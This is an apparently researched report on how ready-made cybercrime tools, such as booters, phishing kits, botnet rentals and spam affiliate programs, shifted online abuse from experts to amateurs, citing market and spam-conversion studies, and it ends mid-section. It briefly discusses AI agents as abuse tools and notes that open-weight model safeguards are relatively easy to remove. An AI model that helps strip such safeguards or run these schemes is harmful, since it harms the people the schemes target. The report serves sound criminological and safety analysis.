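# How ready-made abuse tools moved online abuse from experts to amateurs, and what this suggests for AI agents

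## What does it mean for an abuse tool to become a commodity?

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or website with traffic until legitimate users can no longer reach it. Someone who starts from nothing has to write software that takes over other people's devices, spread it, and keep the resulting network, a botnet, under control. US authorities accuse a 23-year-old man from Ottawa of work of this kind. In April 2026 they charged him with offenses related to developing and operating KimWolf, a botnet that infected more than a million devices, as Alaska Native News reported after his arrest. (The charge is an accusation, not a conviction.)

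Another person can get a smaller version of the same result from a website called a booter, or "stresser". *Cybercrime*, a survey of the field for criminologists by Collier and Hutchings, puts the cheapest subscriptions at around $5 a month. The customer needs a PayPal account and the opponent's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the customer enters the address, picks a type of attack and a duration, and pays, and the site automates the rest.

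Commoditization separates these two people. It turns something that only experts could make into a standard product that others can buy, rent or copy, and one seller's version works about as well as another's. For the buyer, "knowing what to buy" replaces technical knowledge, as *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) puts it. This lowers the skill barrier, which is the knowledge a person must have before an attempt can succeed.

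In this report, the toolmaker writes a tool, the operator runs it as a service, and the user directs it at a target. One person can fill several of these roles. The KimWolf charges, for example, cover both development and operation. An amateur is a user who could not have built the tool, so even a swindler with twenty years' experience is an amateur if he rents a botnet he couldn't build. *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022) adds that skilled people invent and package the tools but leave the attacks, and the legal risk, to others with less technical ability and more tolerance for that risk.

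### Kits, services, shared code and leaks

Tools reach their users in four forms, and each leaves a different amount of work to the user.

A kit is a packaged set of files that the user installs and runs. It automates the attack, so offenders do not have to program it each time. Collier and Hutchings note that some kits also come with a graphical interface, updates and customer support. The user has to arrange everything else. The buyer of a phishing kit, for example, gets the files for a fake login page that captures passwords, but still needs somewhere to host the page, a way to bring victims to it, and a way to turn passwords into money. If the installation breaks, the buyer has to fix it or find someone who can.

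Under crime as a service, the operator keeps and maintains the tool, and the user needs only a motive, a target and a small payment. Booters work this way. Unlike traditional botnets, they run attacks through central, rented infrastructure that the customer never has to touch (Antoniuk, *Poland arrests four in global DDoS-for-hire takedown*). Denial-of-service attacks are hard to turn into a stable income, and operators solve that problem with little effort by selling subscriptions for short attacks. Users also have to place some trust in the operator, who holds the customer records and whose service ends when the operator stops running it.

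Openly shared code is free. An author posts it on a forum or a public code site, sometimes for a harmless purpose, and anyone can copy it. Code for social bots, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software, is shared this way. But the user has to find a version that still works, install it, and adapt it whenever the platform changes, usually without technical support. Because this takes skill, free code can be too difficult for someone who could easily use a paid service.

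In 2011 the source code of Zeus, a popular program for attacking bank accounts, leaked, and its sellers could no longer make a profit from it. According to Collier and Hutchings, businesses then emerged that hired out networks of computers infected with Zeus. The code was now free, but anyone who downloaded it still had to get it running, spread it and manage the infected machines. People with the skill to do this for others were best placed to gain, so the leak probably created new operators before it created many new users.

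### From hackers to customers

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) presents the history of skill in cybercrime as a history of industrial organization. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a very small number of fairly skilled people met on electronic bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried, often successfully, to break into corporate and government networks. Attacks were rare but could be very disruptive.

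The World Wide Web brought many newcomers into the hacker underground. By the later 1990s it looked like a craft trade, with a small core of respected experts and a larger group of novices who ran other people's programs with little idea of how they worked. The experts insulted these novices as "script kiddies", or "skids", but running borrowed scripts was also a kind of apprenticeship, since a novice could pick up real skill over time.

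Abuse tools next became services, a change that grew out of customer support. Buyers found the programs hard to use, so a second market grew up in helping them configure and run the tools. As the tools became more standard, producers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. Hughes and colleagues write that cybercrime has gone through something like an industrial transition since the 2000s. One group specializes in breaking into systems, another rents out botnets, and low-paid workers with almost no technical skill can run some of the steps. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) had already described a loose federation of specialists whose separate offerings gave a criminal entrepreneur dozens of parts to assemble into a scheme.

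Collier and Hutchings divide the resulting population into layers. At the top are the people who find new weaknesses in software, "probably only a few thousand in the world" excluding legitimate researchers and governments. A slightly larger group turns these discoveries into tools. Bigger groups run the infrastructure and answer customers' complaints. Below them are the script kiddies, who buy and sell tools, and then a mass of customers with no skills at all. These customers are the new group, and unlike script kiddies, who might eventually learn the trade, they learn very little from subscribing to a booter. Running a booter has also become less appealing, because the work is mostly system administration and customer service, and people increasingly leave out of boredom.

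Even the toolmakers rarely invent much. According to Hughes and colleagues, new classes of vulnerability come mainly from universities, security companies and government agencies, while the underground is better at adapting mature technology and building businesses on it.

The evidence for this history is limited. Collier co-wrote both accounts, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Collier and Hutchings focus on communities in the United States and Europe, and Hughes and colleagues leave out organized crime groups and states. The figure of a few thousand experts is a guess, and there are no figures for the lower layers.

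### AI agents as tools of this kind

An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools, and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent plans, adapts when outcomes are uncertain, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web. Hughes and colleagues describe programming agents, whose mechanism is fairly simple. Developers train a model to write commands, such as those for reading or changing a file. Ordinary software carries out each command and gives the model relevant files, and the process repeats in a loop.

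Guardrails are the training, filters and account checks that a provider uses to stop a model from helping with harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "safeguard" for any measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Some guardrails work only when the provider runs the model on its own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces, are available for anyone to download. Anyone can then run the model outside its maker's control. The maker cannot recall it after release, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes the safeguards of such models as relatively easy to remove.

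Of the older forms, an agent on a provider's servers looks most like a service. The user types a request, and another party runs the system and can close the account. But a booter's operator sells attacks, while a model provider tries to refuse requests for them. An open-weight model spreads more like shared code, and its user needs hardware and has to do some setup unless somebody else hosts it.

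The larger difference is that an agent is a general tool. A booter does one thing, and the buyer of a phishing kit still has to host, configure and repair it. An agent could in principle do those tasks as well. Hughes and colleagues found little sign in underground forums that unskilled offenders use agents this way.

### Offenders, attempts, successes and harm

Saying that a tool "increased abuse" can mean that it increased the number of offenders, attempts or successes, or the amount of harm. These measures can differ widely. A thousand teenagers who each disconnect a rival from a video game for a minute add far more offenders, attempts and successes than one competent group that disables a hospital, but they do much less harm. An abusive scheme also has several stages, so a tool that speeds up one stage can multiply attempts without increasing successes if another stage remains a bottleneck.

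Published figures often blur the distinctions. In September 2026 the US Justice Department announced the seizure of domains belonging to NightmareStresser, one of the longest-running booters (*FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown*, Alaska Native News, 2026). *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites court documents linking the site to hundreds of attacks since 2022. *FBI Seizes NightmareStresser DDoS-for-Hire Domains in Operation PowerOFF* (Waqas, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of "attacks and attempted attacks", about a thousand times as many. Greig also cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users. The lower count would mean at most one attack for every 550 users, which is hard to believe of a leading commercial service. The higher count, roughly one attack per user, is more plausible, but it combines attempts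 with successes, so it doesn't show how many targets went offline.

The number of users is just as uncertain. In an international operation in April 2026, police identified and warned 75,000 booter users, while the seized databases held millions of accounts, according to Hackread's *Operation PowerOFF*. One person can open several accounts, and some account holders presumably never paid for an attack, so counting each account as an offender will overstate the total, perhaps many times over.

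Operators have reasons to exaggerate how many attacks they attempt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, announced the American part of the same operation in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. It wrote that two of the seized sites each "purport to launch" tens of thousands of attacks a day. Collier and Hutchings, relying on research from 2019, put the total for all denial-of-service attacks at tens of thousands a day or more. Either the trade had grown enormously by 2026 or the sites were exaggerating to attract customers, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

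Successful attacks leave few traces. Most denial-of-service attacks are short and hit home connections, and most go unreported, partly because a victim may well mistake one for a fault on the line. Harm can also move in the opposite direction from the number of attempts. Woollacott (2026) reported in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that attacks might be becoming fewer but more intense, as attackers turned to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. Intensity is only a proxy for harm, because a huge flood that a well-defended company absorbs may do less damage than a small one that cuts off a school during an exam.

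All these figures depend on who records them. There is no central place to report cybercrime, so police forces, banks and platforms each see a fraction. Surveys of the public fill part of the gap, but their results depend heavily on the questions. Collier and Hutchings report that the measured crime rate doubled when the crime survey for England and Wales first included fraud and computer misuse in 2016, although offending itself had not suddenly doubled. Even then, the survey asked individuals and not organizations, and it could count only people who knew they were victims.

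Companies that sell security products see far more attacks than any survey records, but they also profit from alarm. Hughes and colleagues warn that these companies' case studies can present a small experiment by a few offenders as a major trend, and that security vendors and AI companies generally do not publish the data behind their reports. A documented case shows that something happened at least once, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

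Detection also changes over time. Defenders catch much bulk abuse by recognizing the wording and templates that mass-produced tools repeat. A better filter raises the number of recorded attempts even if offenders do nothing new. When offenders use an AI model to vary the text of each message, filters can miss more of them, so the recorded number can fall while the true number rises. A ten-year trend in detected phishing emails therefore partly reflects changes in filter quality.

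Even with a perfect count, we would not know how much of the abuse the tool had caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and the same comparison applies to booters and kits. Some buyers would have attacked anyway in other ways, and demand can rise for reasons unrelated to any tool. Transactions on one underground market increased significantly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when forum members were writing about boredom and money troubles.

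## Which parts of abuse can be bought, and which still take skill?

If a beginner could buy every part of a fraud, there should be an active trade in those parts. In 2018 van Wegberg and colleagues looked for that trade on eight anonymous markets, websites where strangers sell each other illegal goods, mostly drugs. Their data start in 2011 with the original Silk Road and end in 2017, just before police shut down AlphaBay, the largest of the eight.

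The reason for studying anonymous markets comes from economics. A business can make a component or buy it. Buying works well when the component is standard, because an unhappy customer can go to another seller. If the component has to fit one scheme, or the two sides must keep working together after the sale, it is safer to make it in-house or find a trusted partner. Anonymous markets suit standard goods because they hold payments in escrow, buyers leave reviews, and neither side has to deal with the other again. A criminal component that has become a commodity should therefore be for sale there.

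### What eight markets sold

Van Wegberg and colleagues started from what a buyer would need. They examined eight known ways of making money from online crime, including extortion, click fraud, fake technical support and the resale of stolen cards. Nearly all depend on the same four stages: developing a tool, distributing it to victims, taking over a machine or account, and cashing out, or turning that access into money. The researchers divided these stages into 13 components.

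They then set aside the drugs and most other physical goods, leaving about 44,000 listings. They labeled 1,500 of these by hand, used keyword searches to find more examples of the rarer components, and trained a program to sort the rest by the words in each listing. On average, the program found about three quarters of the listings in a category. To estimate sales, they counted each buyer's review as one purchase at the price advertised at the time. Many buyers leave no review, so the revenue figures are minimums.

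Just over 30% of the listings offered supplies for crime as a business. A slightly larger share was for personal use, such as stolen Netflix accounts, fake IDs and pizza vouchers, and the remainder consisted of custom orders and miscellaneous goods. The business supplies were distributed very unevenly:

| Component | Listings | Sellers | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 |
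| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | $97,280 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | 148 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 |
| Botnets | 125 | 79 | $46,904 |
| Exploits (code that uses a software flaw) | 115 | 75 | $17,603 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | 65 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | 75 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,182 |
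| JavaScript malware, web injects, customer support | none found | – | – |

Cash-out brought in about 93% of the revenue. Everything else together earned roughly $610,000 in six years.

The label "cash-out" is misleading because most of these listings sold materials for the last stage of a fraud, not the service of completing it. The size of the category therefore doesn't show that beginners could pay someone to complete that stage. The largest group of listings offered computer-generated card numbers that pass a simple check but that no bank has issued. Next came the full details of stolen cards, and then guides to making money. Someone who buys a card number still has to get money out of it without alerting the bank, and someone who buys a guide still has to carry out every step. A few sellers did offer the service itself, for example by exchanging bitcoin for $10,000 in cash.

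The other categories had gaps too. Two brands of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, dominated the malware listings. The exploits were mostly ordinary ones for Microsoft Office and web browsers, at a median price of about $5. A rare exploit for an iPhone would sell privately or on a specialized market. Phone sellers offered lines and hacked accounts, but scammers probably needed help talking victims into a scam. Nobody offered web injects, which alter a bank's page in the victim's browser, or customer support to guide inexperienced victims through paying a ransom.

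Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that commoditization was "spottier" than earlier writers had assumed. The FBI estimated that ransomware took in more than $1 billion in 2016, while the markets sold about $2 million of business components of all kinds that year. If newcomers could simply buy the parts and share in those profits, they should have been buying many more of them. The researchers inferred that some stages were still bottlenecks. The missing components were probably hard to produce, or required the buyer and seller to keep cooperating after the sale.

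This inference is reasonable, but revenue is a poor guide to the number of users, because a buyer can use a $5 program for months and pass on copies. Review counts are more useful. Over the whole period, buyers left 2,446 reviews for malware and 968 for botnets, which suggests thousands of sales rather than hundreds of thousands. Growth is harder to judge. Leaving out cash-out, monthly revenue rose from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017. The paper describes the overall trade as growing rapidly in one passage and finds no evidence of rapid growth in another. A tripling from such a small base could support either description.

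Much of the trade also happened elsewhere. Anonymous markets don't suit subscriptions, schemes that pay partners a commission, or sellers who don't work in English. One young booter operator reportedly earned $385,000, about eight times the revenue of the entire botnet category on the eight markets. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines the sale of crypters, programs that disguise malware from security software, on the forum exploit.in. The researchers missed some sales even on the markets they studied. They estimated AlphaBay's total turnover, drugs included, at $223 million, while a US court filing put it at $450 million, a figure they considered somewhat too high. An empty row in the table therefore means that the researchers found no one openly selling that component in English on these sites before mid-2017.

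### Why a profitable secret is rarely cheap

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by Herley and Florêncio, concluded from low prices that the stolen goods on open sale are easy to acquire but hard to turn into cash. It asked why anyone would sell a stolen card number for 50 cents when the account behind it held $2,000. In one exchange on the open chat channels that preceded the anonymous markets, a participant valued 40,000 financial accounts, with a face value of $10 million, at less than $500. A seller who could empty the accounts would do so, or would find a partner willing to do it for much less than 99% of the money.

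Cheating lowers prices further. The economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how it can destroy a market. Suppose the quality *q* of the goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller will accept any price above *q*, and each buyer would pay up to 1.5*q*. Everything would sell if buyers could see the quality, but if only the seller knows it, a price *p* attracts only goods with a quality between 0 and *p*, which average *p*/2. Buyers will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* for these goods, which is less than *p*, so nothing sells at any price.

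Stolen data fit this description well, since a buyer can't tell whether a card works or whether the seller has already sold it to ten other people. Participants called sellers who cheat "rippers", and Herley and Florêncio treated the risk of meeting one as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card leads to a typical loss of $350. If banks stop 90% of the fraud, a genuine card is worth $35 to the buyer. If the card sells for $3.50 and buyers want to double their money, then 35 × (1 − *q*) must equal 7, where *q* now stands for the share of rippers. That makes *q* 0.8, so four out of five sellers would be rippers.

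That result depends heavily on how much fraud we assume banks stop. If they stopped 98% of it instead, a genuine card would be worth $7, and the same price would make sense even if no seller were a ripper. We therefore can't use the example to estimate how common cheating was. Under either assumption, though, a beginner who buys a card gets something of little value.

Herley and Florêncio expected two tiers to form. Organized groups would deal repeatedly with partners they trust, avoid the ripper tax (the money lost to cheats) and make most of the profit. Newcomers and people without connections would trade in the open, mostly with one another and with cheats. Escrow and reviews later reduced the risk of cheating on anonymous markets, so this part of the argument applies less to AlphaBay than to a chat channel in 2009.

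The argument is also weaker for tools than for stolen cards, because a toolmaker can sell the same kit many times, while a thief can empty an account only once. Selling a kit may even be a better business than using it, since the income is steadier and the buyers take most of the legal risk. A kit can therefore be cheap and still useful. But a low price does suggest that the kit contains no secret whose value depends on few people having it, which fits the absence of rare exploits from the markets.

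### How a criminal technique grows

A component can be on sale for years before anyone builds a large business on it. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and examines it as one would a start-up. Hughes and colleagues summarize its account as six stages, from the conditions that make a crime possible to the limits on its growth.

Ransomware, for example, depended on organizations keeping valuable data on connected computers, and on cryptocurrency, which let them pay a stranger. The barriers to entry included writing the program and getting it onto a victim's machine. One way to scale was to let partners use the program for a share of the ransom. Each new victim then created more work, such as negotiating and helping people to pay, and this became a bottleneck. Growth also required weak defense, for instance because the offenders lived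 where the victim's police couldn't arrest them. Eventually the market becomes saturated, when offenders compete for the remaining victims who are both vulnerable and willing to pay.

Mailing lists are a clear example of saturation. Herley and Florêncio point out that a phisher who buys a list of addresses will catch fewer people if others have sent similar messages to the same list that week. The seller can copy the list at no cost, but each additional buyer makes it less valuable to the others.

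In this account, technical skill is one of several possible barriers to entry. A kit can remove that barrier and still leave the user without a way to grow. Criminal start-ups can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so they have to fund new products from their own profits. A post about the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

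Some of the work that remains is dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes an underground economy that has come to depend on shared infrastructure. Commoditization doesn't remove the work of keeping its servers running and replacing the ones that hosting companies close. Hughes and colleagues regard administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, especially when police and infrastructure companies keep interrupting the work.

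The evidence for the boredom argument comes from interviews and forum posts. In a review titled *Cybercrime Is (often) Boring*, a blogger at Stratigery objects that the paper contains no numerical data. Such evidence can show that upkeep is tedious and that people resent it, but not how many schemes fail because nobody wants to do the upkeep.

### A model with four stages

To see how these obstacles combine, suppose a scheme has four stages and succeeds only if all of them do. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Someone starting from nothing has a 0.05 chance of obtaining a working tool, a 0.5 chance of running it properly, a 0.3 chance of avoiding detection and a 0.1 chance of getting paid. The whole scheme's chance of success is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00075, or about one in 1,333.

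A kit then goes on sale that raises the first chance from 0.05 to 0.9. This makes the scheme 18 times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success is still only 0.0135, or about one in 74.

| Stage | Chance without the kit | Chance with the kit | Further gain if this stage became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the tool | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1-fold |
| Running it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Avoiding detection | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3-fold |
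| Getting paid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| Whole scheme | 0.00075 | 0.0135 | – |

Before the kit, the tool was the main bottleneck, and a guaranteed working tool would have multiplied successes by 20. With the kit, the main bottleneck is payment. Improving the kit further would add almost nothing, since even a perfect one would raise the total only to 0.015. A service that doubled the chance of getting paid would double successes, so both toolmakers and defenders would gain most by focusing on payment.

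Kits also attract more people. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, the expected number of successes rises from fewer than one to 135. That is a 180-fold increase in victims from a tenfold increase in attempts. Nearly all attempts still fail, with failures rising from about 999 to 9,865.

Attackers who fail still harm others. Herley and Florêncio compare a phisher who obtains 100 passwords per million emails with one who obtains a single password. The second earns far less but causes similar spending on filtering and customer support, and a similar loss of trust. Amateurs who make almost no money can therefore cause much of the total harm.

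The 180-fold figure holds only if newcomers handle the other stages as well as their predecessors did. If their chances at each of the three remaining stages are half as good, the success rate falls to about 0.0017, little more than twice the original rate. A popular kit may also be easier for filters to recognize. If the chance of avoiding detection drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the kit makes the scheme 6 times as likely to succeed, rather than 18 times.

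But repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A person who can't build a tool will fail every time, while someone with a working kit can try again an hour after a spam filter catches their message. Each try has a 1.5% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries is about 78%. Low success rates protect people much less when each attempt takes almost no money or effort, at least until the attacker runs short of victims.

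Some abusers, such as a teenager who wants to disconnect a rival from a game, don't need to get paid. Without a payment stage, the same kit raises the chance of success from 0.0075 to 0.135. A kit helps most when a scheme has few other stages, which may help explain why van Wegberg and colleagues observed that highly commoditized services such as booters seem to attract mostly consumers who attack other consumers.

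### Was technical skill ever the main barrier?

There is some merit in the further argument that technical skill was never what held most offenders back. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, and explain how incentives encourage the exaggeration. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker was brilliant. If people routinely overstate the skill behind attacks, they will also overstate how much a ready-made tool changes.

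Organization matters, and a beginner who can buy a ransomware program for a few dollars cannot buy a group that resembles a firm. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry that includes managers, street criminals and protectors as well as coders, where many offenders work in such groups. His examples are DarkSide and REvil, which were behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya.

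Doyle and Moschetta (2026) take the opposite view in *Tracking the unseen*. They write that crime as a service opened cybercrime to organized criminals with relatively little technical expertise, and that this increased both the number of offenders and the volume of attacks. But an organized group may have had money launderers and recruits for years and lacked only technical expertise, so buying a tool would remove its main obstacle. For a lone beginner who can't launder money, the same purchase would remove only one of several obstacles. The two views concern different buyers, so they conflict less than they first appear to.

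The evidence suggests that once usable tools are cheap, writing code is seldom the main obstacle to making money from online crime. For abuse that doesn't have to make money, it may well have been the main obstacle until someone began selling the attack as a service. Hackers in the 1980s had to build their own tools, and skill looks unimportant today partly because tools that replace it have circulated for decades. Even with those tools, keeping a server online and staying ahead of filters still takes technical work.

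Recent research hasn't established how large the effect was. Mauko, Johnson and Mariconti (2026) reviewed 195 academic articles and reports from outside academic publishing in *Cybercrime as a Service*. They expect further commercialization to lower the barrier to entry, make attacks more sophisticated and make services harder for the authorities to shut down. Organized crime groups and extremists may also become customers, they write.

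This was a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and how. It didn't measure how many people entered cybercrime because a service existed, and the expectation of lower barriers in 195 publications may be a repeated assumption that few of them tested. In 2018, Van Wegberg and colleagues had already found industry reports on commoditization "somewhat alarmist".

A direct test would compare abuse before and after a tool went on sale. If technical skill had been the main barrier, both attempts and completed schemes should rise sharply. If getting paid had been the main barrier, attempts should rise much faster than criminals' income. Spam and phishing allow something close to this comparison, because researchers have measured both the number of messages and the money they brought in.

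## What happened when spam and phishing kits went on sale?

In the early years of spam, one person or a small team found a product, built a website, sent the messages, took the payments and mailed the goods. By 2012 few such spammers were left. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012), attribute this to specialization, with different people running different parts of the business. Someone who wanted to send spam no longer needed their own product to sell or their own network to send it from.

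### How the work was divided

Affiliate programs supplied the product. Their operators ran online shops, often pharmacies, and handled card payments, customer service and delivery. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers and usually received 30% to 40% of each sale. Amazon and other legitimate retailers use the same arrangement. Affiliates liked it because they could concentrate on advertising and move to another program if one closed, and operators liked it because they paid only for advertising that worked. Hundreds of affiliates could try out ideas at their own expense, and the program lost little if many of them failed, so an open program had little reason to turn beginners away.

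Spammers could rent a botnet, a network of infected computers, to send their messages. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of all spam at its peak in May 2009. Its operators rented it out through a web page in Russian or English, where clients wrote the message, chose a mailing list and set a starting time. Clients who got stuck had an instruction manual and a support team.

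Stone-Gross and colleagues also obtained a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers traded, and collected its prices. A million email addresses cost $25 to $50. Sending a million messages cost $100 to $500, but a client could instead rent a botnet capable of sending 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.33 per million at full capacity. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that advertising by post cost at least $250 per thousand pieces.

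Spam senders no longer had to know how to build a botnet, but newcomers needed connections as well as money to enter this market. Spamdot.biz required referrals from at least three established members, or a recommendation from two of the most trusted ones. More than 90% of its 1,929 members were Russian speakers.

Spammers sent a huge amount of email while this trade flourished. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. Stone-Gross and colleagues cite a Symantec estimate that in 2010 spam made up more than 89% of all email, and that botnets sent about 88% of the spam.

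Defenses also pushed up this volume, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the sale of tools. When mail servers began to refuse messages from known spamming machines, spammers moved to hijacked computers that nobody had reported yet, and they sent more messages when filters caught most of them. The volume also didn't keep rising the whole time the tools were on sale. By 2012, after the closure of several botnets, hosting companies and affiliate programs, spam's share of email had fallen to historic lows. It had been creeping back up since April of that year, according to Symantec figures reported by Krebs (2012) in *PharmaLeaks*, a blog post about the paper of the same name.

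### From 350 million messages to 28 sales

Whether a renter could make money depended on the conversion rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale. Before 2008 there was only anecdotal evidence of this rate, because the obvious way to measure it is to send spam. Kanich and colleagues avoided this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that was already sending spam. Storm's master servers passed instructions through a middle layer of infected machines to the machines that sent the messages. The researchers ran eight of the middle machines and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. Recipients got spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

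The largest campaign advertised a pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the pharmacy's site let visitors fill a shopping cart and showed an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale, which probably overstates sales a little. In the records McCoy and colleagues later analyzed, about 9% of orders at real spam pharmacies never led to a completed payment.

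These were the results for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Messages a mail server accepted | about 82,700,000 | 4.2 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 12.4 million |

The campaign's 347,590,389 messages led to 28 orders, a conversion rate of about 0.000008%. The orders were worth $2,731.88, just under $98 each, so a million messages brought in $7.86. If the affiliate program kept half, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, the sender was left with $3.93. At the time, the going price for sending a million messages was reportedly a little under $80. A customer who paid that price for the whole campaign would have spent more than $25,000 to earn less than $1,400. The price would have had to fall by a factor of 20 before buying the service made sense.

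On Spamdot.biz, the bulk price was about that low. Suppose a renter paid $10,000 for a month and sent 3 billion messages with the same results as Storm. Sales would come to about $23,600. Before paying for addresses, the renter would lose about $600 with a 40% commission or make about $1,800 with a 50% commission. This estimate is rough, because Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate to other campaigns, and with only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the result by a third in either direction. But it suggests that an average renter came close to breaking even. To make a good profit, the renter had to do better than average at something the rental didn't include, such as finding good addresses.

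Storm also spread through fake greeting cards that required the victim to download and run a file, which the researchers replaced with a harmless one. In one campaign, 83.7 million messages led 316 people to run it, or one for every 265,000 messages. That is about 47 times the pharmacy rate, mostly because visitors were more likely to follow through after clicking. As in the four-stage model, payment was a severe bottleneck: about 8% of visitors to the greeting card site ran the file, while less than 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything.

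The eight machines handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers. The pharmacy results, scaled up to the whole botnet, imply sales of about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign had run without a break. Press reports had quoted an IBM employee saying that Storm's spam earned millions of dollars a day.

Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, because nobody could profit from it after paying the retail price to have it sent. The pharmacy messages also went to nearly the same mix of email domains as the messages that spread the botnet, which only the operators had reason to send. The researchers inferred that the market for spam services was still immature, and that a team had to be able to do everything itself to profit from spam. Leaked business records later suggested otherwise.

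### What the affiliates earned

The records became available because the owners of rival Russian pharmacy programs fell out. People on each side, or their sympathizers, broke into the other side's systems and passed around what they found. McCoy and colleagues analyzed the accounts of three programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which covered more than $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. The researchers had earlier placed their own orders with all three programs and found every one in the right database, which is evidence that the stolen records were not forged.

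Most affiliates earned little. The median annualized commission was $292 at GlavMed and $428 at RX-Promotion, both open programs, and $3,320 at SpamIt, an invitation-only program that specialized in email spam. The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of the revenue, and the five most successful each earned over $1 million within twelve months.

Experience probably explains part of the gap. Affiliates who had joined before 2008 generated 69% of GlavMed's revenue and 54% of SpamIt's up to April 2010, while those who joined in 2009 or 2010 generated less than 10%. Some difference was inevitable because newer affiliates had less time to sell. But a shortage of buyers doesn't seem to have limited the newer affiliates' sales. GlavMed and SpamIt each steadily gained around 3,500 new customers a week, and McCoy and colleagues found no sign that the market was saturating.

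The people who built or ran the botnets weren't necessarily the best earners. SpamIt paid the operator of Storm only $169,000 for direct advertising, and the operator of MegaD, another large botnet, $308,000. The second most successful affiliate made almost $3 million from spam sent through several botnets, including MegaD and Cutwail. The affiliate probably rented them. This suggests that skill in advertising could pay better than skill in building botnets, but it doesn't prove that an amateur could become rich, because we don't know whether the affiliate could have built a botnet. The highest earner made $4.6 million and appears to have relied on web advertising.

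The $169,000 is about a tenth of what Kanich and colleagues' estimate implies, since half of $3.5 million in yearly sales is $1.75 million. Storm's operator may have also advertised for other programs, or rented the botnet to affiliates who collected the commissions themselves. The estimate may also have been too high. If renting explains much of the difference, the market for spam services was already more developed in 2008 than Kanich and colleagues believed.

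The programs kept a smaller share of each sale than their affiliates did. RX-Promotion kept 16.3% of its revenue over seven months in 2010 after paying for commissions, drugs, shipping, card processing and other costs. McCoy and colleagues consider 10% to 20% typical of a successful program. But a program earned this on every affiliate's sales. McCoy and colleagues estimate that SpamIt was likely to clear over $10 million in a year when its largest affiliate might make $2 million.

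Few people were involved in this spam trade. SpamIt had 305 active affiliates over about three years, GlavMed had 1,037, and RX-Promotion had 415 in a single year. Some probably worked for more than one program, and many advertised through search engines. Spam for the three programs still made up more than a third of all spam email, according to the researchers' earlier measurements. Bought and rented tools let hundreds of people, or a few thousand at most, send billions of messages a day. The sale of these tools seems to have increased the number of spam attempts much more than the number of offenders.

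### Same botnet, different results

Researchers can use Cutwail's records to compare people who used the same tool. In August 2010, Stone-Gross and colleagues located 30 of its control servers and asked the hosting companies to shut them down. More than 20 servers went offline, and some of the companies gave the researchers access to 16 machines. Their databases went back to June 2009 and listed 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message. Mail servers accepted 517 billion, or about 30%, and spam filters presumably then removed many more. More than half of the failed attempts were to addresses that didn't exist.

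Stone-Gross and colleagues could separate the activity of nine clients. Four of them illustrate the range:

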